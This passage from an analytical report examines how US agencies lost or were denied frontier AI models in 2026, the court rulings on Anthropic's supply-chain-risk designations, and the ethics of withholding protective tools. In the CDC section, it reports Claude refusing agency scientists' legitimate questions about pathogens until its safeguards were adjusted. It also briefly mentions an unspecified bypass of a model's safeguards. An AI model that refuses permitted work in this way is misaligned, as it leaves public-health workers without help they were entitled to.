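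Companies report some other crimes far more often. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Software can identify known illegal images by checking them against a list, but no similar list exists for identifying what a person intends to do.

The police can also ask the company for data about someone they already have grounds to suspect, which avoids most of the false alarms that come from scanning everybody. From January to June 2026 OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations, 620 for other data, such as account details, and 28 emergency requests. In the previous six months it received 75 content requests, 224 requests for other data and 10 emergency requests, and disclosed data in response to 62, 146 and 1 of them respectively, according to OpenAI's *Report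 on Government Requests for User Data*. These figures cover all kinds of crime, so they are a poor guide to terrorism cases.

### Evidence, hope and secret claims

The best-supported approach is to follow known suspects and their contacts closely, and language models should reduce the work involved. The evidence for this approach comes from older methods, so agencies still need to measure what a model adds. They could give two teams of analysts the same seized files from a closed case, let one team use a model, and record how long each takes to find the known accomplices and how many innocent people it suspects. If the team with the model were faster and no less accurate, there would be a strong case for using the model.

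Reporting by developers to the police has some promise, since a few attackers do describe their plans to chatbots. OpenAI intends to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027. It has not promised to include the two figures that would be most useful: how many of its referrals the police considered justified, and how many violent offenders had used ChatGPT without being referred.

There is little evidence that searching a whole population can find unknown terrorists. An agency that believes a model can do this could test it on data from before past attacks, excluding any attacks the model learned from, and count how many attackers and how many other people it flags. The agency could publish those totals without revealing its method. If it says its successes are secret, the public cannot tell an effective programme from an ineffective one like the bulk collection of phone records,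 which its operators also considered worth keeping.

An independent review may eventually supply some of what is missing. In March 2026 August Pfluger, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on counterterrorism and intelligence, asked the GAO to examine how terrorists use AI and how agencies have changed their work in response. He also wants to know how agencies work with technology companies to detect extremists, according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026). The GAO accepted the request but told MeriTalk it could not begin until staff finished other work.

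## What happened when agencies lost or were denied a model

If frontier models help agencies as much as officials hope, losing one should visibly harm their work. Several American agencies lost Anthropic's models in 2026, and British testers reportedly had to wait for new models from two companies. The US government ended or delayed access in most of these cases. The only case in which a developer's own safeguards interfered was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025.

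### Four weeks without Claude

Agencies lost Claude because Trump ordered them to stop using it. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 but had not stopped supplying the model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, agencies obeyed the order quickly. Leaders at Homeland Security, which does much of the country's counterterrorism work, ordered Anthropic's tools blocked with firewalls. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it would disable its staff's version of Claude. On 2 March it told staff to find out which of their work depended on Claude and what could replace it.

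The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories, told its teams to "pause work" on NNSA-funded projects that used an Anthropic model, and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies also stopped using Claude.

On 26 March the court suspended Trump's order and the supply-chain-risk designation. The administration then cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). The ban therefore lasted about four weeks for civilian agencies, though some may have restored access later or not at all.

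Much less is known about what work stopped. In its account, the court doesn't name any laboratory project, disease investigation or terrorism case that suffered. Some agencies were only testing Claude or using it for office work, so perhaps little of importance stopped. But the laboratories' work is often secret, and agencies have little reason to publicize damage caused by the president's order. The lack of reported harm is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

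In the clearest example of a replacement, a contractor that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model to serve the Food and Drug Administration. The court doesn't say how long the change took or whether the new model worked as well. By late May, Livermore was also working with OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind on medical countermeasures, so a national laboratory could find another supplier for biodefence work, but nothing indicates that GPT-Rosalind took over anything Claude had been doing.

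### The Pentagon's slower removal

The Pentagon gave itself far more time. In early March its chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days at most, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Officials called Claude an unacceptable risk, but they evidently did not think the department could stop using it immediately.

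Parts of the government also kept adopting new Anthropic models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in April the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) adds that the White House was soon drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation. Officials apparently wanted Mythos for cybersecurity badly enough to accept the contradiction, which suggests that they considered no rival's model an equal substitute at the time.

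The September ruling by the appeals court in Washington lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). However, the law firm Steptoe writes in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the department had still not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting database by mid-October, and that the exclusion can't take broad effect without one.

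Outsiders don't know how much of the military's work still depends on Claude, and the department may not know either. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's possible uses of the model. That examination would also have shown what the department was likely to lose by removing Claude.

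### Eighteen days without Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June the Trump administration directed Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to US citizens. The company had 90 minutes to comply and no way to check the nationality of all its users, so it shut down both models worldwide, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*. Officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic considered the bypass too narrow to justify the order. The company restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government, according to Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026).

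Few people can have depended on Fable 5, because Anthropic had released it only three days before the order. Biologists probably lost the least, because the model still blocked almost all biology requests. A vaccine team would presumably have kept using an older model.

The loss was greater for people who defend computer systems. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had been giving vetted organisations access to its Mythos models to search software for weaknesses. By the company's own count, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws between April and late May, or about 200 a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. If the work had continued at that pace and everyone had lost access, an 18-day shutdown would have delayed the discovery of about 3,600 flaws.

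The real number must be lower, because IBTimes UK reports that some American partners kept Mythos Preview. An 18-day delay does harm only if an attacker finds and exploits the same flaw before defenders can fix it. No one has publicly linked such an attack to the shutdown.

### The NSA loses access

On 19 June the NSA told some of its analysts that they would lose access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The report relies on two anonymous sources, one of whom said the agency might still have access to earlier versions. A US official quoted second-hand said the NSA's red teams had also lost access. These teams break into the government's own networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does. They had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing, not under a separate agreement.

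Mythos seems to have been valuable to the NSA. Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that the model broke into almost all of its classified systems within hours. An official said that Warner had misunderstood and that the director was describing an authorised test of internal networks. But even a much less dramatic result would give the agency good reason to keep testing.

The restriction was aimed at foreigners, and NSA employees are American citizens, so the agency seems to have lost the model as a side effect of the general shutdown. It isn't clear why the government did not exempt its own staff. If access returned on 30 June, the analysts were without Mythos 5 for about 11 days, but the NSA has not confirmed that or said what they used in the meantime. The work that Defense One describes is cybersecurity, so we can learn little from the episode about finding terrorists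 or treating disease.

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had worried that a supplier might cut off a model mid-operation. In June the government itself gave the order that led to the cut-off. A contract allowing every lawful use would not have protected the NSA, because Anthropic had not objected to anything the agency was doing.

### British testers told to wait

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) usually tests such models before their public release. But *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House asked both companies to withhold these models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems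 to conflict with AISI's usual practice, unless American authorities had tested each earlier model first.

The companies would have withheld the models at their government's request. Neither company had confirmed the report when Kelly published it, and the report gives no date by which AISI could expect access. It was also the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

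Another supplier can't make up for this kind of loss. A police force that is refused Opus 5.5 can translate a suspect's messages with GPT-6 Sol, but testing a different model won't show whether Opus 5.5 could help someone make a weapon. AISI could buy ordinary access after the release, but the public safeguards would interfere with its tests, and any warning would come after customers already had the model. American testers could share their results, but Britain would have to take them on trust.

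### The CDC's refused questions

The CDC's case is the most relevant to biodefence. In 2025 the agency used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, presumably because CDC scientists often ask it about dangerous pathogens. Anthropic says it worked promptly with the government and other companies to make the model suitable for the agency. The district court found nothing to suggest that the CDC was unhappy with the solution.

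The court's account doesn't include the questions, how many of them Claude refused, what the researchers did instead or when the problem began. It lasted until at least 4 December 2025, because Anthropic called it "almost resolved" in one of the emails that Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged from that date onwards. Such a problem would matter little for routine research but could be serious in the first weeks of an outbreak.

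Claude refused the CDC's questions because the agency had a product with the wrong safeguards, not because Anthropic's executives had decided to turn it away. Adjusting those safeguards was probably easier than moving to another company, whose public model might have refused the same questions. The Pentagon later cited the refusals in court as evidence that Claude was unreliable. A health agency could guard against a repeat by testing a model on several hundred questions from past outbreaks before relying on it, and having the developer correct any mistaken refusals.

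### How soon another model catches up

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the median time a model stays in the lead at about seven weeks. An agency that can't get the best model today can therefore often get one at least as good within two months.

That figure can mislead in two ways. The new leading model may come from the same company, which doesn't help an agency that the company has refused. A general ranking may also hide a longer lead in one field. A company could be overtaken in mathematics and programming while its model remained the only one that gave reliable advice on growing a difficult virus. For biodefence, it would be more useful to know how long one developer stays ahead of all others in virology.

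About two weeks after Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 in the June shutdown, OpenAI and the administration regarded OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-5.6 as "on par" with it, according to an unnamed source quoted in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI has an interest in that comparison, but officials apparently agreed with it. By this rough test, Mythos 5's lead in ability had lasted only a few weeks.

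However, most of those who had lost Mythos 5 could not simply switch to GPT-5.6, because the White House asked OpenAI to offer it only to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told employees this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a later CNBC report that the government must approve the partners in both Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute this. When one government controls access to every leading model, having several suppliers protects its agencies and allies much less.

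Neither companies nor governments can withdraw an open-weight model that an agency has already downloaded. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. The gap may have changed since then, and judging by RAND's tests it may be smaller in biology. If three months is about right, an agency that every frontier developer refused could still use models only about that far behind the best.

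An agency running an open-weight model would need its own chips and engineers. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American intelligence agency would be reluctant to trust one with its secrets. But a model three months behind the frontier can still translate a bomber's messages or summarise hospital reports.

### Changing supplier on a classified network

An agency cannot use a better model on a classified network until it has approved the model. Anthropic's security clearance took 18 months, about 11 times Epoch's seven weeks. The government's cloud suppliers and the Pentagon also test each new version of Claude before staff may use it in operations. A rival's model would presumably face similar checks.

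The work goes beyond approval because contractors have built Claude into their own products. Trade associations told the district court that their members would have to re-engineer what they sell to the government. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called Claude the military's "single most widely deployed AI system", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He saw no sense in removing it just as troops were becoming skilled with it.

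OpenAI had an agreement for classified networks within a day of Trump's order, and xAI received its certification in the same week. But both had begun preparing before the order, and a company can sign an agreement before its system is working. The 180 days the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude are probably a better guide to how long a full replacement takes.

On these networks, how quickly an agency can replace a model depends more on its preparation than on which company has the better model. Suppose a rival needs 7 weeks to match the lost model, the agency then needs 8 to test the rival's model, and contractors then need 12 to rebuild their software. The change takes 27 weeks, or 20 if the rival's model is just as good from the start. If the agency has already approved the rival's model and uses it alongside the first, staff can switch within days.

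Slow approval also reduces the value of having the leading model. If testing takes longer than seven weeks, a model that was the best in the world when it arrived will often have been overtaken before anyone may use it. Agencies on classified networks must therefore be used to working with older models.

### When one company's refusal would matter

An agency that loses the best model can usually use the next best, so the harm from a refusal depends on the difference between the two. This harm can be small even in an emergency. Suppose infections double every 5 days and officials can't respond until scientists have analysed the virus. If having no model delayed the analysis by 49 days, infections would multiply by about 900 in that time. If using a slightly weaker model delayed it by one day, infections would rise by only about 15%. For most analysis, one day is a far more realistic estimate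 of the delay a single company's refusal would cause.

A company that refused to help with translation, reports or searching a suspect's files would therefore do little damage, provided it gave notice and the agency could buy from a competitor. Refusing only one use would do even less. If a competitor accepts that use, the agency may lose almost nothing, but the first company's refusal also does little to protect the public. Whether the company is right to refuse anyway is a moral question that can't be settled with market data.

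Refusing access would do real harm if a company had no close rival in a specialised field. For example, if only one model could reliably predict which mutations would make a vaccine ineffective, withholding it from the vaccine's designers could delay their work by weeks. Suddenly withdrawing a model from a system that troops or analysts use every day could also be dangerous, even if equally good models were available. And if a company won't let a government institute test its model, no competitor can provide that access instead.

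The refusals would also matter more if companies made them together. If every frontier developer had joined Anthropic's refusal in February, as some Google and OpenAI employees hoped, the Pentagon's main substitute would have been open-weight models.

Agencies can limit most of these risks by keeping a second model approved and giving it some real work every week. They would have to pay for two systems and train staff on both. That is expensive if the first supplier never leaves, but probably worth the money for a system that people's lives depend on. The second model should come from a different company and, for America's allies, ideally from outside the United States, since the June order cut off customers who had no dispute with Anthropic.

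## Who has the authority to set the limits

An agency with a second supplier can keep working if the first refuses, but somebody still has to decide what the agency may do with either model. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon brought American courts close to that question in 2026. The judges decided what the government may do to a company that tries to forbid the use of its model for mass surveillance, but not whether an agency may use a model that way.

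### Two laws on supply-chain risk

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March.

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2011. Lawfare traces it to a foreign intelligence service's use of malware on a USB drive to get into the Defense Department's classified networks. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. He must first find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered.

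The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions to it, extract data or otherwise manipulate it.

Suppose a company sells the Army a translation model that declines to translate interrogations, and the contract says so. Under Section 3252, a court would ask whether the company is an adversary that might subvert the Army's systems, which seems far-fetched. A much closer question, under Section 4713, would be whether building in the refusal counts as manipulation.

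### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the designation under Section 3252 was unlawful. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, whereas Anthropic had argued openly for its restrictions. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

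Emil Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Pentagon regulations assign that risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it himself while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company might disable or alter Claude mid-operation. When it became clear that Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it, the government argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to deploy it, and that many other software suppliers could attempt the same thing.

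She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove this under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Michael's memo helped Anthropic's case because he gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk.

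The government replied that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this. The restrictions had been in force for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. When she asked at the hearing whether the First Amendment would bar the government from ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

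Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. The company learned the reasons for its designation only by suing, and an earlier reply could have corrected Michael's mistake about remote access. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, finding that the company had not proved it. She also left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means.

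Thayer (2026) makes the main objection to Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He is a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and he filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. He agrees with Lin that invoking national security must not end judicial review, but he thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when the supplier of a critical model reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to treat the first one as a saboteur.

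### The ruling in Washington

On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Katsas considered it the secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology.

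The majority read "manipulate" broadly. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, this reading can cover ordinary model training, safeguards and contractual limits if they risk denying the government a function it needs, even if the supplier means no harm. The judges reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even though the company cannot change the model afterwards. They relied on the possibility of updates and on occasions when Claude had refused government tasks. Lin had considered one of these, the CDC's trouble with the commercial model, and seen no sign of malice or negligence.

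The two courts had the same facts and record, and the wording of the laws explains only part of their disagreement. Lin found no discussion of milder measures in the record, while the appeals court thought the Pentagon had adequately shown that none would be enough. Both courts found that officials had skipped required steps. The appeals court called the lack of advance notice a harmless error, but Lin did not think the lapses in her case were harmless, because Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had been better informed.

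They also disagreed about motive. The majority in Washington concluded that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. In April, the same three judges had already described that refusal as the impetus, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The refusal was surely one cause, but Michael complains about the press in his memo, so it is hard to see how the company's advocacy played no part.

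Deference to the government probably mattered as much as the evidence. When the judges declined in April to suspend the designation, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war. Lin said that she also owed the government deference, but found nothing in the record to defer to.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. A good argument supports her view. "Sabotage" and "extract data" describe hostile acts, and courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list, such as "manipulate", in light of the specific words before it. If training a model to decline some requests is manipulation, then every frontier developer manipulates its models, and the Pentagon could exclude any of them. The majority's best reply is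 that Congress wrote "any person" where it had earlier written "an adversary", and presumably intended the change to matter.

Anthropic lost its case over one designation and asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it. The case was still open in mid-November. Anthropic won its case over the other designation, which rests on a different law, and Lin's permanent injunction against that designation stands.

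For contractors, the surviving designation is much narrower than the boycott Hegseth announced. It applies only to contracts that a contracting officer has written it into. Under such a contract, a shipbuilder may have to stop using Claude in the software it delivers to the Navy and in designing that software, but it could probably keep using Claude for payroll.

The National Law Review notes that the ruling could turn a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers into one the government can use against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operations. Other developers can still criticise the Pentagon and decline its business, but they now risk a formal finding that they endanger national security if they sell with exclusions or train a model to refuse certain work.

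### Whether the government could compel a company

In February Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. He designated the company instead, so the courts never had to decide whether he could use the Act this way. Lin mentioned the threat only as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require a company to accept a government order and fill it ahead of its other customers. The government would have a strong legal case for using the Act to get access to a model that the company already sells. If an epidemic broke out while the developer's servers were full, for example, moving vaccine designers to the front of the queue would be close to what Congress intended when it passed the Act to supply the Korean War.

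Whether Anthropic could reject an order over the order's terms is a harder question. Federal regulations under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is such a term. The government could reply that the phrase refers to matters like price and delivery, and that the policy was not firmly established because Anthropic had offered to drop most of it.

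Forcing a company to alter a model would be harder still, though the Pentagon might not need to. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk but cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The two exclusions exist only in the contract, so lifting them would require a different contract but no new software. But removing refusals that Claude learned in training would require Anthropic's engineers to build a product the company does not offer, and the regulations also let a supplier reject an order for an item it doesn't supply.

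The government could cite General Motors in response. In March 2020 Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to make the company produce ventilators, which it had not made before the pandemic. But GM was already working on them, so this is a weak precedent for compelling an unwilling company.

The FBI's dispute with Apple may be a better guide. After a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would weaken the lock on one attacker's iPhone. The Justice Department relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that gives courts a general power to issue the orders they need. Apple argued that Congress had never authorised such a demand, and that forcing its engineers to write code was compelled speech. The FBI got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case, so no higher court settled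 the question.

Anthropic's lawyers would probably make similar arguments about retraining Claude. They would find it harder to claim that Congress had been silent, because it passed the Defense Production Act to compel production. Their free-speech argument would be at least as strong as Apple's, since retraining could change how a model answers on many subjects. The government could probably compel a company to supply an existing model in a real emergency, but it might well lose in court if it ordered the company to train out the model's refusals.

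### Agreements outside the courts

Most of the other arrangements between the government and developers are voluntary, at least in form. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, test their major models before and after release, though no statute required them to. The accord of 29 September 2026 between the White House and AI developers is also voluntary, so a company that broke it might be embarrassed but would not be breaking the law.

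The June 2026 executive order on early government access to new models has more force, but mainly inside the government, because an executive order binds the agencies that answer to the president. It can bind a private company only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power, as the Supreme Court made clear in 1952 when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. The next president can also revoke the order.

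The White House's role in choosing early users is harder to classify because developers' participation may be voluntary only in name. With the June shutdown in mind, a developer may well agree to a request it could legally refuse. The ruling in Washington adds to the pressure to agree.

An informal request also avoids the checks that apply to a formal order. When Hegseth designated Anthropic, he had to put his reasons in writing and notify Congress, and a judge could later compare those reasons with the evidence. If an official calls a developer and asks it to drop a customer from a trusted-access programme, there may be nothing for a court to review. The customer, perhaps a foreign vaccine laboratory, might never learn why it lost access.

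### Companies, the executive, courts and legislatures compared

Nobody has all the knowledge needed to set good limits. Developers know best how their models fail, and agencies know what the threats are and how the models' answers are used. Michael's memo shows how badly an official can misunderstand a product, while Amodei could not tell Bloomberg whether the military had used his company's tools in a deadly airstrike. Judges depend on what the parties put before them. Lin relied on sworn statements by two Anthropic executives about how the company delivers its models, because the government offered nothing to contradict them. A congressional committee with clearances is the best placed of the four to learn the whole story, because it could question both sides in private.

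Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees. Section 3252 requires a discussion of milder measures, but none of the letters contained one, and the committees did not request it. Just Security had warned that congressional overseers should not take lightly the use of a security power to settle a dispute over contract terms.

The executive acts far faster than the courts, and legislation usually takes longer still. On 27 February, Trump and Hegseth took little more than an hour to cut Anthropic off from the whole government. Judge Lin suspended their orders 17 days after Anthropic sued, but the court in Washington took 200 days to rule. If the leading model changes about every seven weeks, as Epoch estimates, it changed about four times in those 200 days.

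Speed matters most when an agency needs permission for something new, such as tracing an unknown pathogen, and much less for a lasting prohibition. Congress could spend two years debating a ban on compiling files on every resident of a city without endangering anyone in an emergency, provided the ban allowed exceptions.

Courts give their reasons in public and do not depend on the next election, but the government can sometimes keep a case away from them. Section 3252 restricts judicial review when the secretary limits what he discloses about a designation. According to another Lawfare article, Anthropic had several ways around this restriction. It did not stop Lin, and the government filed its whole record publicly. In a case that involved real secrets, the government might rely on the restriction more.

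Minorities cannot safely rely on any of the four. Elected officials answer to majorities, and a majority may accept surveillance of other people, as it did with the 2002 registration scheme for men and boys from mostly Muslim countries. Courts are supposed to correct this, but in 1944 the Supreme Court accepted the military's reasons for removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast, a decision it has since disowned. In 2013 it dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages.

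The 2013 case shows how unusual Anthropic's position was. The company could sue because the government had punished it in public. If a model ranked a family's location records as suspicious, the family would probably never find out, and so could not sue. A developer's exclusion can protect such a family without a lawsuit, but only while the developer keeps the exclusion and the agency doesn't buy from anyone else.

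All this favours dividing authority among legislators, agencies and developers. Legislators should set a few lasting prohibitions, because their rules apply whichever supplier an agency uses. Agencies should make operational decisions within those rules. Developers should disclose what their models cannot do reliably, and remain free to decline a sale without being branded a threat. Until legislators act, a company's exclusions may be the only protection available, though they are a poor substitute for law.

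### What Congress could settle

Congress has already considered restricting the government's purchase of personal data. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying personal records that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. The Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

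A law like this would prohibit much of what Amodei's exclusion on surveillance prohibits. It would also apply if an agency used Google's model or an open-weight one, so the agency could not escape it by changing supplier. Legislators could write exceptions that hurried contract negotiators would miss, such as one letting epidemiologists use anonymous phone-movement data during an outbreak.

Reporting requirements, like the one for secret searches under the PATRIOT Act, would be easier to pass. Congress could require security agencies to report each year, in secret if necessary, how many people's records they searched with a model and what share of those searches concerned terrorism. Committees could also insist on reading the contracts, which Senator Warren has asked to see.

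Congress should also clarify whether Section 4713 covers refusals that a supplier has openly disclosed or only tampering. If Congress meant only tampering, a short amendment would end the argument between Henderson and her colleagues. The Pentagon would lose little, because it can already decline to buy a model whose terms it dislikes. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, contrasts those ordinary procurement channels with the rarely used law that the Pentagon chose.

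Doubtful cases would still need a quick decision, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act offers a precedent. Under the act, the attorney general can authorise surveillance in an emergency but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let an agency act at once when a pathogen appears or a missile is on its way, without asking the AI company for permission, and then defend its decision to a judge.

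That court also has a serious flaw, because for years it heard only the government's side, and it repeatedly approved bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In 2015 Congress let it appoint outside lawyers and technical experts to give another view. A court that reviewed the use of frontier models would need such experts even more, and many of the people best qualified to advise it work for the companies that sell the models.

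## Whether withholding a protective tool is a moral wrong

A developer that is legally free to refuse an agency access may still do wrong by refusing. Philosophers have long argued about when people must help strangers and when they may decline to take part in something they object to. Their arguments mostly concern individuals, such as a passer-by at a pond or a chemist looking for work, so they need some adjustment to apply to a company whose customer is a government.

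### The duty to rescue

The best-known argument for a duty to help is in Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even though his clothes will get muddy. Singer thought it made no moral difference whether the child was ten yards or ten thousand miles away. He was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal. Keeping them alive for a year would cost about £464 million, and donors had given about £65 million.

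If the vaccine designers who depend on one company's model to predict dangerous mutations are willing to pay, the company would sacrifice even less by helping them than the man at the pond would by saving the child. Singer was writing about individuals, but the people who run a company can also prevent deaths with little sacrifice, and it is hard to see why incorporating a business would release them from the duty to do so.

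Singer's principle would demand much more than a sale. He denied that giving to famine relief is charity, which people may praise but not require, and he would presumably say the same of free access for a team working on an Ebola vaccine. Many people find this too demanding, since it could require a company to keep giving its product away until it had nothing left to sell. But someone who rejects that conclusion can still think a company should sell a life-saving tool at full price.

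Singer's principle does not require anyone to help if doing so would cause something comparably bad or be "wrong in itself". Pulling a child from a pond does not give the child a means of harming others, but an agency that gets a model to find bombers might also use it to compile files on every resident of a city. A developer that expects this can accept Singer's principle and still decline. It then has to show that the danger is real and that a narrower sale, with exclusions or for biodefence only, would not avoid it.

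Singer pointed out that the passer-by's duty is no weaker if other people are standing around the pond doing nothing. But he accepted that it matters whether others have already helped or can be expected to. So a developer can't excuse itself by pointing to three rivals with suitable models if none of them is likely to supply the agency.

Singer noted that if everyone gives at the same moment without knowing what the others are giving, they may give more than the refugees can use. Developers could make the opposite mistake. If four of them each declined a biodefence contract because they expected one of the other three to take it, the agency would get nothing, although each company's reasoning looked sensible. A company can avoid this by asking the agency whether it has another supplier before accepting or declining.

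### Doing harm and allowing it

Singer treats failing to prevent a death as very serious, but most people think killing is worse. Philippa Foot defended that view in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In one of her examples, a hospital has a scarce drug that will save either one patient who needs the whole supply or five who each need a fifth of it. The doctors may give it to the five and let the one die, but they may not kill a healthy man to make a serum from his body, even to save five others. Foot argued that this is because our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to help them.

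Warren Quinn argued in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences: The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (1989) that harming someone is harder to justify than failing to help him, because a person should have the main say over what happens to his own body and life. If others were allowed to injure him whenever that did more good overall, he would in effect be a common resource. He has no similar claim on everyone else's help, because such a claim would give him a say over their lives.

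If a terrorist bombs a station after a company declined to help find him, the terrorist does the harm and the company has at most allowed it. If an agency uses the company's model to pick out a suspect, and armed officers raid an innocent family's house as a result, the agency does the harm. The company contributed to the raid by acting and to the bombing only by failing to act, so Foot's and Quinn's view gives it more freedom to decline than Singer's does. Declining can still be wrong on their view, since Foot thought the duty to help was real, and a man who left the child in the pond could not defend himself by saying that he only allowed her to drown.

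Quinn also counted a failure to act as a way of doing harm if the person lets something harmful happen because it serves his purpose, which would cover some kinds of refusal. If a company let an outbreak-warning system stop working because it wanted better contract terms, it would be using sick people's danger as leverage. That is much worse than deciding not to bid for the work.

Bernard Williams thought the distinction between doing and allowing had great moral significance but was unclear in ways that make it fail in very difficult cases (Smart and Williams, *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, 1973). One such case is a supplier taking away a tool it has already provided.

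### Withdrawing a tool that people rely on

Foot distinguished two kinds of "allowing": failing to stop something already under way, and removing an obstacle that holds it back, as when someone pulls a plug and lets the water out. A company that never supplies a program for screening DNA orders has done the first. Switching off a working program seems to be the second, which looks much more like causing harm.

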